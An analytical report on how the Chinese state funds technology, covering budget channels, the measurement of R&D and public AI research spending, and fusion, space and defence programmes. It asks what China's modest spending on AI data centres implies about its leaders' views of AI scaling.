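# China's state technology spending and what it shows about Chinese views of AI scaling

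## The question, and how the Chinese state pays for technology

China's government pays for many large technologies at once, including fusion reactors, spacecraft, missiles, power lines, railways, computer chips and artificial intelligence (AI). But it spends less on AI data centres than American technology firms do. Some analysts infer that China's leaders doubt that ever larger AI models will lead to general or superhuman intelligence. Others attribute the gap to a shortage of advanced chips, or cite official texts and the aims of Chinese laboratories as evidence against such doubt.

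Four terms recur in this dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. The Chinese term for it, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", so an official who uses it may mean something more modest. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI, and it depends mainly on the number and quality of advanced chips. Scaling means improving AI with more compute, more data and larger models. People who hold the scaling view expect this to lead to AGI.

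A government that accepted the scaling view of AI would have a motive to buy as much compute as it could, which is why people look to budgets for evidence of that belief. Such purchases appear in accounts as capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres rather than on research or running costs. It is harder to tell whether a lack of such purchases shows disbelief in scaling. That depends partly on how money reaches technology in China and what the published figures measure.

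### From a Party priority to a budget line

A priority normally starts in the Communist Party, whose Central Committee issues recommendations for the next five-year plan, the state's main planning document. The government drafts the plan from these recommendations, and the legislature, the National People's Congress, votes on it. The current plan, the 15th, covers 2026 to 2030. Its closing chapter, in the English version of EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, sets out the later steps. Central bodies write thematic plans for single fields. Provinces write their own plans and submit them to the national planning authority, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which checks them against the national plan. The provinces in turn guide cities and counties.

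Annual plans then divide the five-year goals into yearly steps. The NDRC (2026) reports on the annual plan to the legislature each March, and the finance ministry presents its budget at the same session. In 2026 the legislature approved the budget on 12 March, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). Officials are meant to choose projects that fit the plan, then allocate money to those projects.

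The plan's targets for grain output, energy capacity and carbon intensity are "binding", and specific officials answer for them. Its target for research and development (R&D), growth of more than 7% a year across the whole of society, is "anticipatory", meaning the government commits only to creating favourable conditions. The government could do little more, since companies carry out most Chinese research.

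Local officials have targets too, and these can produce spending that nobody in Beijing wanted. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the 15th plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described how local governments raced to build data centres to hit regional digitalisation targets, often without regard for the local grid or for demand. The new plan includes an instruction to coordinate where such centres are built. A half-empty data centre in a poor province is therefore weak evidence of anyone's views about AI, because it may only show that a local official had a target to meet.

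### The channels

The science and technology line of the central budget is the most visible channel. The Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) puts it at 426.4 billion yuan for 2026, about $62 billion and 10% more than the year before. According to China Daily (2026), that is about 9.4% of central spending, and no other major category will grow as fast. The money supports national research programmes, work on "core technologies" and basic science, on which the ministry plans to spend 16.3% more. Some of it goes to the National Natural Science Foundation, the country's main funder of basic research, which has a 2026 grant budget of 41.86 billion yuan (CGTN, 2026).

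China's defence budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan (China Daily, 2026), more than four times the central science budget. The published total does not show how much goes to military research. CSIS, an American think tank, notes that leading unofficial estimates put actual military spending 30 to 40% above the official figure.

Local governments spend more on science than the central government does. In 2025 they spent 871 billion of the 1.32 trillion yuan that all levels of government put into science and technology, according to Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026). Much of this money still comes from Beijing, because central transfers made up 10.2 trillion of the 22.4 trillion yuan of revenue in local general budgets that year. Local governments also depend on land sales, which have been falling, so a province may lack the money for a priority it fully shares with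 Beijing.

A guidance fund is a state-sponsored investment fund that, unlike a grant program, takes stakes in firms and seeks to draw in other capital. Acharya and Arnold (2019) described the usual pattern in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. A central or local body pledges a small sum of its own and asks venture capitalists, large companies and state-owned enterprises for a much larger one. Because state-owned enterprises contribute, part of the outside capital is also state money. The firms that receive investment may spend only a fraction of it on research.

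State-owned enterprises are a separate channel. They pay part of their profits into a state capital budget, and these payments came to 855 billion yuan in 2025. Spending under that budget was only 265 billion, while central and local governments moved another 574 billion into their general budgets. But the larger sums never enter a government budget, because when a state-owned grid company or railway builds something with retained profits or loans, the spending appears in the company's accounts.

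Borrowing pays for much of the rest. The central government plans to issue 1.3 trillion yuan of ultra-long special treasury bonds in 2026, of which 800 billion will go to "major national strategies" and security capacity in key areas. Local governments may issue a further 4.4 trillion yuan of special-purpose bonds, which they can use to replace hidden debts and settle overdue bills as well as to invest. Both kinds of bond are outside the general public budget, which is the budget most headlines report.

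State banks also lend to technology companies. Policy banks, of which China Development Bank is the largest, exist to finance government aims and raise most of their money by selling bonds. Commercial banks follow official priorities too. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote in the DigiChina forum that some large banks were aiming to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30%, and that loans to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. These loans cost the state only any discount on the interest and the losses when borrowers fail.

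The remaining channels are even harder to trace. Firms can deduct twice their eligible research spending from their taxable profit. At the standard corporate tax rate of 25%, every 100 yuan of this spending saves 50 yuan in tax, compared with 25 yuan for an ordinary expense. The state gives up this revenue but records no expenditure. Some local governments cut electricity prices for data centres, and others issue computing vouchers that cover part of a firm's cost of renting computing time. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a survey of Chinese industrial policy for AI, lists subsidised vouchers among the forms of support available at every layer of the industry, from chips to robots. The 15th plan adds support for government purchases of computing services and for leasing compute.

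### What the totals measure

China's total R&D spending was 3.93 trillion yuan in 2025, or 2.8% of GDP, according to figures the National Bureau of Statistics published on 16 October 2026. This was 8.2% more than in 2024. The 2020 total was 2.44 trillion yuan, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China's Capacity for Sci-tech Innovation Greatly Enhanced* (2026).

Government spending makes up less than half of this. Enterprises accounted for 77.4% of the total, government research institutes for 11.6% and universities for 8.7%. These shares are based on who does the research, so the enterprise share includes state-funded projects carried out by firms. It also includes state-owned companies, so it does not measure private money.

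Adding the government's 1.32 trillion yuan to the national total of 3.93 trillion would count some money twice, because part of the government's money pays for research already in that total. In the general budget, national spending was 28.7 trillion yuan in 2025. The central government's 14.5 trillion and local governments' 24.4 trillion add up to more than that because the central figure includes 10.2 trillion in transfers that local governments then spent. Analysts can also double-count guidance funds when one state fund puts money into another.

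The Chinese state tends to announce more spending than it carries out. Trivium China's *Science budget to rise 10% for third year* (2026) describes planned increases, but the central government's actual science spending rose by 7.1% in 2025, to 387.7 billion yuan, or 97.4% of the budgeted amount. Growth was slower over a longer period. MERICS (2026), a German research institute on China, calculated that science spending by all levels of government rose by 27% between 2019 and 2025. Total government spending rose by 20% and defence spending by almost half. MERICS still thinks the 10% increase planned for 2026 may mean that science has become a higher priority, but it doubts that strained public finances can sustain such increases.

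The gap between the money announced and the money spent is far wider for investment funds. A fund's registered capital is the amount its investors have promised to contribute, which they can pay in over several years. Its target size may be larger still. Acharya and Arnold counted more than a thousand guidance funds at the end of 2018, with targets of over $1.7 trillion and committed capital of about $584 billion. Funds typically spend their money over as long as ten years, so a fund announced at 100 billion yuan may spend an average of 10 billion a year, if it receives all the money.

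American figures need the same treatment. RAND contrasts Chinese investment with Stargate, the data-centre project led by OpenAI, and gives its size as "$100–500 billion". The partners said they would deploy $100 billion at once and aimed to reach $500 billion over four years. Neither figure is comparable with a Chinese ministry's annual budget.

Converting yuan into dollars can make spending appear to grow when it hasn't. In March 2026 CGTN's *Graphics* (2026) gave the 3.93 trillion yuan of R&D as about $551 billion. Three days later Xinhua's *China hits record R&D spending, unveils innovation push through 2030* (2026) gave almost the same amount as about $569 billion. In October Xinhua's figure was $584.5 billion, 6% above CGTN's, though the yuan amount had barely changed.

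Market exchange rates also understate what money buys inside China, where engineers and concrete cost less than in America. Purchasing power parity corrects for this by valuing the same goods at American prices. CSIS cites one study that used it and estimated total defence spending at about $471 billion, roughly twice the official figure. The correction works for salaries and buildings but not for imported AI chips, which are bought in dollars, so no single conversion is right for a programme that buys both local goods and imported chips.

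The plan's target is for R&D spending to grow by more than 7% a year at constant prices. On that basis, it grew by 9.1% in 2025. The statistics bureau's figure of 8.2% is lower because it is in current prices, and prices fell. Growth of exactly 7% a year would take R&D spending to about 5.5 trillion yuan in 2030, in 2025 prices. Although 7% is below the 2025 rate, it is a minimum, so the target doesn't necessarily mean that planners expect growth to slow.

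The underlying returns are also somewhat noisy. Slides from a training session in Kunming for officials who collect research statistics from universities, *2025年科技统计工作总结与回顾* (2025), report large gaps between the quick returns in January and the full annual ones. Sixteen provincial departments had to recheck their numbers, and four corrected them. In one example, the quick return showed R&D growth of 1.8% and the annual return 17.6%. Universities carry out less than a tenth of Chinese research, so such errors will not greatly change the national total, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on one province's figure for a single year.

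### A worked example: public AI research in 2018

Neither the central budget nor the national R&D total lists AI spending separately, so anyone who wants a figure has to estimate it. Acharya and Arnold did this for 2018, in response to claims that Beijing was spending tens of billions of dollars a year. The best-known number came from VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general. In July 2018 she put total spending on AI systems in China at $12 billion for 2017 and predicted at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not mention research or government money, and her method is not public. Commentators still repeated the $70 billion as if it were the Chinese government's research budget.

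Acharya and Arnold started from the finance ministry's accounts, which showed 832.7 billion yuan of government spending on science and technology in 2018. Of this, 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion) was listed under basic research, applied research and experimental development. For each of these categories, they then found a programme whose projects they could inspect, and assumed that AI's share of the whole category was the same as its share of that programme.

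For basic research, they looked at the National Natural Science Foundation. A keyword search of its grants found 1,268 related to AI, which received 3.1% of the funding. The foundation's own statistics for its main programme put the share at 1.2% for AI alone and 3.2% with automation included. For applied research and development, they used the National Key R&D Programmes, through which the central government invites bids for specified projects. They read 40 funding calls covering 594 sub-projects. Of these, 22 explicitly mentioned AI, intelligent systems or AI methods, and 85 qualified under a broader definition that included robotics and "smart" systems. After adjusting for the size of each programme, they estimated that AI received between 3% and 13% of the money. They rounded the upper figure down to 10% because many of the "smart" projects probably spent heavily on hardware.

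Estimating military research required more guesswork because the ministry had left 308.8 billion yuan of the science total unexplained. To set an upper limit, Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it was military, which they thought highly unlikely. Following earlier scholarship, they counted about 60% of it as R&D. Lacking better evidence, they assumed that AI's share was similar to its share in civilian research.

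| Kind of research | Total in 2018 (billion yuan) | Assumed AI share | AI research (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 |
| Defence | at most 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 |
| All | | | 13.5–57.5 |

At the exchange rate they used, their overall estimate is $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion. They attached "very low certainty" to that range and asked readers to rely only on its order of magnitude. They had low to moderate confidence that public AI research cost a few billion dollars, and moderate to high confidence that it did not cost far more.

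The arithmetic supports this difference in confidence. All the civilian R&D that the ministry reported, plus the highest guess for military R&D, comes to about 622 billion yuan. Spending $20 billion on AI research would have taken 22% of that total, while the generous reading of the funding calls put AI's share at 13%. The $70 billion figure is more than all the civilian R&D spending the government reported for 2018. Tens of billions therefore remains implausible even if one doubts nearly every assumption in the table. The estimate also put Chinese spending in the same range as American plans for the 2020 fiscal year, which were nearly $1 billion for civilian AI research and about $4 billion for defence.

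Guidance funds were the obvious place to look for more AI spending, and Acharya and Arnold estimated them separately. They identified 48 funds with a plausible interest in AI and combined fundraising targets of $628 billion. Reports suggested that guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets, so the 48 would have had at most $209 billion. If they had invested a fifth of that in 2018, matching the yearly pace of the state's large chip fund, they would have invested about $40 billion. Most of the funds covered many technologies, so Acharya and Arnold put the portion for AI at between $2 billion and $8 billion, on assumptions they called very generous. This money was investment in companies, not research spending.

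The estimate describes a year before the boom in large language models, and its shares for AI come from project lists that are now seven or eight years old. It also covers only research, so it would have missed any programme of data-centre building. RAND's survey of June 2025 covers the state's policy tools one by one and gives sums for some of them, such as $8.2 billion for a state-led fund for AI start-ups. RAND compares that support with tens of billions of dollars of private AI investment by Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and judges that private innovation, with state support, accounts for most of the industry's growth.

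## Fusion and space programmes

China's government funds fusion and space projects with distant and uncertain payoffs. China's first large fusion machine started up in the early 1980s, and the country still gets no electricity from fusion. Some of the space missions it plans will never earn money. These programmes are strong evidence that a reluctance to fund such projects does not explain China's modest spending on AI data centres.

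### What a tokamak does, and what no machine has done

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, which releases energy as heat. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, as fuel. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber that heats the fuel to about 150 million degrees Celsius, which CNN (2024) describes as ten times the temperature of the sun's core. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles, and magnets hold it away from the walls. A power station would use the heat from fusion to turn turbines.

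The usual measure of progress is energy gain, or Q, which is the energy fusion releases divided by the energy that goes into the fuel. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at small fuel targets instead of using magnets, became the first laboratory to exceed a Q of 1. By 2025 it had exceeded 4. No tokamak has reached 1. JET, a European machine in Britain, holds the tokamak record of 0.67.

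A Q of 4 is still far below what a power station would need, because the ratio leaves out most of the electricity that runs the machine. SCSP, an American think tank that convened a commission on fusion, expects most companies to aim for a Q of 30 or more (SCSP, 2025). A power station would also have to run for long periods, make its own tritium and withstand constant bombardment by neutrons. No device yet combines high performance with the duration, repeatability and supporting technology needed for practical electricity generation, according to *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), a comparison of five national and regional programmes by Fusion for Energy, the European Union's fusion organisation.

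### The machines in Hefei

The Chinese Academy of Sciences has run the Experimental Advanced Superconducting Tokamak (EAST) in Hefei, Anhui province, since 2006. In January 2025 EAST sustained a plasma for 1,066 seconds, up from its earlier record of 403 seconds. A French tokamak reached 1,337 seconds the next month.

Besides how long a machine can sustain a plasma, physicists look at its "triple product", which is the plasma's density multiplied by its temperature and the time it holds its energy. SCSP notes that EAST's record run scored fairly low on this measure. Caleb Harding reports in *All In On Fusion*, a ChinaTalk essay, that some specialists find the Chinese records "unremarkable" for this reason. EAST is good evidence that Chinese engineers can control a plasma for a long time, but not that they are close to net power.

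Its successor, the Burning Plasma Experimental Superconducting Tokamak (BEST), is under construction about a mile away. Its designers aim for a Q between 1 and 5. Fusion for Energy gives late 2027 or early 2028 as the target for first plasma and about 2030 for breakeven. Harding could not find an official cost for BEST, but a user of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, put it at 8.5 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion).

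China plans to follow BEST with the China Fusion Engineering Demonstration Reactor (called the Test Reactor in older accounts). It is meant to produce about a gigawatt of fusion power and start operating in the 2030s, but construction had not begun when SCSP reported in October 2025. To prepare for it, China has spent about $570 million on a campus in Hefei where engineers develop and test components.

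Sources give different dates for useful electricity from fusion. MacroPolo's *China’s Scaling Prowess Comes For Fusion* (2025) gives an official target of 2040 for generating power from a first experimental reactor. Fusion for Energy gives 2050 for commercial power, while a 2022 timeline from Chinese research institutes, cited by Harding, gives 2060. Even the 2050 date is four five-year plans beyond the end of the current one. Fusion for Energy also cautions that many dates in the field are developers' own targets, which no one has independently checked.

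China is also backing other designs. In Nanchang, a state company and a private one plan a hybrid plant called Xinghuo, in which fusion would drive nuclear fission. They are aiming for 100 megawatts by 2030 at a cost of $2.76 billion, and were still raising the money in October 2025. In Mianyang, the China Academy of Engineering Physics is building a laser facility similar to the American one. Analysts expect it to be about 50% larger.

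The academy also designs China's nuclear weapons. It leads several of the country's most advanced fusion projects, according to IGCC, a University of California institute that studies global conflict. A laser that compresses fusion fuel reproduces some of the conditions inside a thermonuclear bomb, so its results can help scientists check weapon designs without a test explosion. The American laser facility has a similar military role. So China would have a reason to fund this branch of fusion even if it never produced electricity.

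Energy security is another motive, since a working reactor would reduce the need for imported fuel. Influence abroad is also a motive. The Star's *Clean limitless energy exists* (2025) suggests that the first country to master fusion could build plants around the world and form alliances with countries short of energy. Prestige matters too, as reflected in the Chinese media's name for EAST, the "artificial sun".

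### A state company and the plan's wording

In July 2025 China set up a state-owned company, China Fusion Energy Co., to turn this research into an industry. It is a subsidiary of the China National Nuclear Corporation with registered capital of 15 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion), according to the American Nuclear Society's *China launches fusion-focused company* (2025). Harding describes it as a coordinator that would take over once a laboratory or private firm makes the decisive breakthrough.

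Spread over five years, the $2.1 billion of registered capital would come to $420 million a year, a little over half the annual American fusion budget. SCSP calls the $2.1 billion a single investment almost three times the size of that budget. This comparison is misleading because it sets registered capital against one year's budget.

The 15th five-year plan mentions fusion twice in the passages on new technology. In the EUCLERA translation, fusion power is one of the "industries of the future", along with quantum technology and 6G. A list of frontier science projects then sets specific tasks, including experiments with burning deuterium-tritium plasma, the tritium fuel cycle, tests of how materials withstand radiation, and superconducting magnets. The plan calls for "feasibility verification of multiple technology pathways", so the planners have not settled on the tokamak. Neither passage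 gives a date or a sum of money.

### Where the $1.5 billion a year comes from

News reports and policy papers often say that China spends about $1.5 billion a year on fusion. The figure comes from Jean Paul Allain, who took charge of the US Department of Energy's fusion programme in July 2023. The American Institute of Physics reported that he gave this estimate to the department's fusion advisory committee while setting out his priorities. SCSP cites his slides, titled *Building Bridges*, as the source.

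In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Slashdot's *China Outspends the US on Fusion*, repeated Allain's figure and added that it was nearly twice what America spent. MacroPolo gave a range of $1 billion to $1.5 billion the following January, and Harding later compared $1.5 billion in Chinese public funding with $800 million in American public funding. These sources may agree only because they all relied on Allain, who knew the field well but also had a budget of his own to defend.

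Two later studies estimated the total by adding up individual commitments. SCSP counted at least $6.5 billion since the start of 2023 and thought the total could be as high as $13 billion. The central government provided 52% of the lower figure, regional governments 26% and private investors 21%. SCSP included China Fusion Energy's registered capital but left out EAST's running costs, university programmes and the Mianyang laser.

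SCSP's commission had an interest in the result, because its members included the chief executives of two American fusion companies, Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, and it asked the US government for $10 billion. AIP reported that Commonwealth's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, cited the commission's range to a congressional committee. CSIS's *Powering U.S. Innovation* describes the whole $6.5 billion as public funds, although about a fifth of it was private.

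Fusion for Energy counted €5.45 billion of Chinese public money for fusion from 2022 to 2025. About €3.73 billion of this was funding for state-controlled companies, nearly all of it the capital of China Fusion Energy and Neo Fusion, the company behind BEST. Anhui's provincial government is Neo Fusion's main backer, though Harding calls the company private. The remaining €1.72 billion includes €431 million of equipment for ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France.

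| Estimate of Chinese fusion money | Period | Average per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allain | 2023 | about $1.5 billion | Spending on fusion energy |
| SCSP, lower figure | 2023 to mid-2025 | about $2.5 billion | Public and private money, including company capital |
| Fusion for Energy | 2022–2025 | €1.36 billion | Public money, including company capital |
| Fusion for Energy, less company funding | 2022–2025 | €0.43 billion | Other public money, including equipment for ITER |

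At recent exchange rates, €1.36 billion is close to $1.5 billion, but this doesn't confirm Allain's estimate, because he gave it before China Fusion Energy existed and Fusion for Energy's average includes all of that company's capital. The difference between the last two rows shows how much the annual figure depends on when shareholders pay. Public spending is probably between $0.5 billion and $2 billion a year, and $1.5 billion is a reasonable guess. Military work on lasers could push the figure higher.

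The claim that China spends twice as much as America on fusion is weaker. It compares an estimate for the whole Chinese effort with the budget of a single American programme, the Department of Energy's Fusion Energy Sciences, which received $790 million in 2025. Fusion for Energy counts €4.97 billion of American public money over four years, or €1.24 billion a year. This is well above the programme's budget, so the figure must include other public money. By Fusion for Energy's count, China's public total is only about 10% larger than America's.

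America leads China in fusion funding once private money is included. Fusion for Energy found that American companies raised €2.41 billion between 2022 and 2025, while Chinese companies raised about €1.5 billion. Public and private funding together came to €7.38 billion in America and €6.94 billion in China. SCSP's figures go back further and show a larger American lead in private capital, with America accounting for $7.57 billion of the $13.9 billion invested in fusion companies worldwide by September 2025.

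### Astronauts, satellites and rockets

China plans to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030. Two new heavy rockets, both Long March 10s, are to launch the lander and the crew separately, and the two craft will dock in lunar orbit. China has already used robots to bring back samples from the far side of the Moon, and it keeps crews aboard its space station, Tiangong, which it finished assembling in 2022. The landing is therefore a much smaller technical leap than a fusion power station. Its main risk is that a new rocket, crew capsule and lander must all work together, on a fixed schedule.

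Neither the space station nor the Moon landing has an obvious commercial return. They serve science, diplomacy and above all prestige, since the landing would make China the second country to put people on the Moon. Their aims are civil, but the China Manned Space Agency, which runs them, comes under the military's equipment department.

Some goals in the 15th plan are even more distant. It provides for a second phase of planetary exploration, a programme to defend against asteroids, and missions to the boundary of the solar system. Voyager 1, an American probe, took 35 years to get there. The plan calls only for feasibility studies on the construction of the International Lunar Research Station, a base that China wants to build with Russia and other partners.

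Satellite internet is closer to a business. Guowang, which belongs to the state-owned China Satellite Network Group, is planned to have about 13,000 satellites in low orbit. Qianfan, a project of a Shanghai company backed by the city government, could eventually have about 15,000. Both began launching in 2024. The American network Starlink has shown that the technology works and that customers will pay for it, so the uncertainty is mostly about whether China can build and launch thousands of satellites quickly and cheaply.

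Reusable rockets should pay off within years, since lower launch costs would benefit every satellite operator. SpaceX first landed the booster of an orbital rocket in 2015. In December 2025 the private Chinese company LandSpace and a Chinese state manufacturer each tried to recover a booster. Both rockets reached orbit, but neither company recovered its booster. The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for reusable rockets in its section on commercial space and for reusable heavy-lift rockets in its section on frontier science.

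The armed forces would benefit as well. A low-orbit network is hard to disable because it has so many satellites, and Ukraine's use of Starlink has shown how valuable it can be in war. The plan's section on commercial space also includes "active space defense" and "swarm intelligent control", which are not mainly commercial goals. The House Science Committee's *Strategic Trajectories* (2025), a briefing for a congressional hearing, names military-civil fusion as one of the strengths of China's space programme. Military-civil fusion is a policy of sharing technology and resources between the armed forces and civilian bodies, and is unrelated to nuclear fusion. Because of this policy, any division of Chinese space spending into civil, military and commercial parts is partly a matter of judgement.

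### How much China spends on space

China does not publish a single space budget, so every total is an outside estimate. The best available estimate is that the Chinese government spent $20.3 billion on space in 2025, compared with $77.1 billion for the United States. Both figures appear in *137 Billion Reasons Why the Space Economy Is Just Getting Started*, an article on the industry website New Space Economy. Its world total of $137.4 billion matches the $137 billion in Novaspace's *Global Space Spending Reaches $137B, Marking a Defense‑Led Era*, so the national figures almost certainly come from Novaspace too.

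Novaspace, a consultancy, has compiled these totals for 25 editions of its report. It adds up civil and military space spending by 95 governments and international organisations. This works well for countries that publish their budgets, but analysts have to infer much of China's spending from its programmes and institutions, and military space work is the hardest part to estimate. The total also leaves out private investment. It is better evidence that China is a distant second to America than of exactly how much China spends.

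The American figure is 3.8 times the Chinese one, but the difference in activity is probably smaller, since a dollar buys more in China. America's lead has also narrowed. Its share of government space spending worldwide fell from over 75% in 2000 to 59% in 2024, according to Novaspace results reported in Satellite Markets' *Defense Spending Drives Government Space Budgets to Historic High* (2025). On the 2025 figures, America's share was about 56% and China's was about 15%.

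Defence made up 54% of world space spending in 2024. That share is weak evidence about China, because American military programmes make up so much of the total. Overall spending barely grew in 2025, though Novaspace's *National Space Programs 2025* (2026) describes this as a temporary plateau and forecasts a sharp rise from 2026.

### What this implies about AI

China is paying for a fusion reactor that it hopes to use commercially in 2050. Its 15th Five-Year Plan also promises better ways to fund "non-consensus" research, meaning projects on which experts disagree, and a research environment that "tolerates failure". A general reluctance to fund long-term or risky projects is therefore a poor explanation for China's restraint on AI data centres.

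Fusion is a different kind of risk from AGI, so leaders who fund it would not necessarily fund a race to AGI, even if they believed in it. Hydrogen bombs and the American laser experiments have already proved that people can release energy through fusion, but engineers may not be able to build a reliable power station at a tolerable cost. With AI, the dispute is over whether scaling leads to AGI at all. An official could reasonably accept the risk in fusion and still reject the one in AGI.

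China can also afford to fund fusion without much confidence that it will work. A programme costing $1.5 billion a year would take about 0.8% of what all levels of Chinese government spent on science and technology in 2025, and would cost $37.5 billion over 25 years. With a 5% chance of success, it would break even, ignoring interest, if success was worth $750 billion. That is less than 4% of China's annual GDP, so a planner who thought fusion would probably fail could still approve the budget.

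The scaling view makes small investments in AI less attractive. If capability depends on compute, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute may end up with a weaker model. Fusion researchers can learn a great deal from one machine before asking for the next, and Beijing can wait for BEST's results before it commits to a demonstration reactor. AI developers also learn from each generation of models, so the contrast is one of degree. Even so, steady, modest funding makes sense for fusion much more clearly than it does for pursuing AGI through scaling.

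Many of these projects also have benefits that don't depend on achieving their main goal. The Mianyang laser is useful to weapons designers, satellite networks are useful to the army, and a Moon landing would bring prestige even if no base followed. The funding is therefore weaker evidence of official confidence in fusion power or a lunar economy than it first appears. Similarly, a government could buy large amounts of compute for military or industrial reasons without expecting AGI.

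Finally, China can manufacture much of what a fusion reactor needs. Harding cites a review that found China ahead in three of the six main industries that would supply a tokamak, and Chinese researchers have developed their own steel for the reactor core. The government can therefore turn fusion funding into machines fairly directly. The best AI chips, by contrast, come from foreign suppliers and are subject to American export controls, so a Chinese government that wanted to spend far more on AI compute might not be able to buy the chips.

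## Missiles and the defence budget

China can build missiles, like fusion reactors, largely with its own factories and materials. According to the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), a yearly report to Congress, China has the world's leading arsenal of hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the US Defense Department.) Much of this build-up serves military goals that China's leaders set before the current AI boom. Some of the money could have gone to AI, but spending it on missiles doesn't necessarily show that they trust familiar weapons more than advanced AI.

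### The official budget and the outside estimates

China's 2026 defence budget is 1.91 trillion yuan (about $277 billion), 7% more than in 2025. This is the smallest percentage rise since 2021, according to China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026* (2026). The Straits Times' *China to spend 7% more on defence amid a widening graft purge* (2026) reports that the budget grew by an average of about 15% a year in the two decades before 2016.

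Beijing calls its defence spending "comparatively modest" as a share of GDP, according to Defense News' *China amps up its 2026 defense budget by 7%* (2026). This is fair, since official spending has stayed just below 1.5% of GDP, according to CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget*, and the 2026 budget is about 1.3% of that year's expected GDP.

The official figure leaves out a good deal of military spending. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* lists omissions such as part of military R&D, parts of the space programme, mobilisation funds and the running costs of provincial bases. The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under military command, has a separate budget, which was 178.8 billion yuan at the central level in 2025. The defence budget also covers a few non-military costs, such as disaster relief, which other agencies should later reimburse.

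The Department of War estimates that China's total military spending in 2024 was $304 billion to $377 billion, or 32 to 63% more than the announced $231 billion. Its estimate adds spending on the People's Armed Police, provincial security, veterans' affairs, mobilisation, defence research and capital projects to the official budget. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates $336 billion for 2025, about 36% above that year's official budget. CSIS attributes such gaps to items the official budget omits. The International Institute for Strategic Studies has a similar figure, $341 billion. The official total is a better guide than it used to be, since the Pentagon thought in 2002 that real spending might be four times as high.

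SIPRI estimates that Chinese military spending rose by 7.4% in real terms in 2025, the largest increase in a decade. Spending was still only 1.7% of GDP, its average from 2016 to 2024, compared with 3.1% in America. The military also takes a much smaller share of Chinese government spending than it did two decades ago. The build-up has roughly kept pace with the economy, so it shows little sign of having crowded out civilian programmes such as AI.

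### What the budget reveals about weapons

China publishes no budget line for missiles. Its defence white papers and its reports to the United Nations divide spending into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. In the mid-2000s each category received about a third. CSIS found that equipment had reached 42.4% by 2024, the highest share on record.

That share of the 2024 budget is about 708 billion yuan, or $98 billion. It also covers ships, aircraft and tanks, so it is an upper limit on missile spending from the official budget that year. Total missile spending could have been higher, because arms companies also receive state investment and subsidies outside the defence budget.

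The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington defence consultancy, estimates China's equipment spending in 2024 at a much higher $158 billion, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon's, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026). The consultancy converted the spending at purchasing power parity. Critics cited in La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026) reject this method and consider the Chinese figures inflated.

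The choice of currency conversion probably explains much of the difference. The academic study that estimated China's total defence spending at $471 billion found that using purchasing power parity instead of market exchange rates made the total about 1.4 times as large. The same adjustment would raise the $98 billion in equipment spending to about $137 billion. The remaining $21 billion could be spending outside the official budget or error.

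### Counting silos, missiles and warheads

Since the budget doesn't show what China spends on missiles, analysts look for the weapons themselves. Silos are the easiest to find, because satellites can photograph them during construction. China has built three new silo fields for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and the Department of War thinks it has probably loaded more than 100 of the silos. A photograph of a closed silo doesn't show whether it holds a missile, so the number loaded is less certain than the number built. Mobile launchers are harder to count because China can move and hide them. One launcher can also fire several missiles in turn, so a count of launchers doesn't give the number of missiles.

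The silos are part of a larger and more expensive system that China is developing so it can launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads land. Its infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Large radars then help confirm the warning. Counting only missiles would leave out the spending on these satellites and radars.

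Missile tests and displays show what China's weapons can do, but not how many it has bought. In September 2024 China fired an unarmed ICBM about 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such launch into the open ocean since 1980. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) notes that in July 2026 a submarine fired what was probably a JL-2 missile more than 7,200 kilometres. China also unveils new types of missile at air shows.

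The growth of the nuclear warhead stockpile is the clearest sign that missiles are a priority. In 2020 the Pentagon put it in the low 200s and expected it to double within a decade. By the end of 2024 it had roughly tripled, to the low 600s. Kristensen and colleagues estimated about 600 warheads in July 2026, with more in production. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) gives an independent estimate of about 620 at the start of that year. It also cites SIPRI's estimate that only about 34 were deployed, meaning on missiles or at bomber bases ready for use.

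The Department of War still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, although it found that production slowed in 2024. To reach 1,000 from 620, China would have to add 76 warheads a year if the deadline is the end of 2030, or 95 a year if it is the start. SIPRI estimates that China added about 20 in 2025, so production would have to accelerate sharply. Two reactors that could make weapons-grade plutonium have also been delayed. However, the forecast made in 2020 proved much too low.

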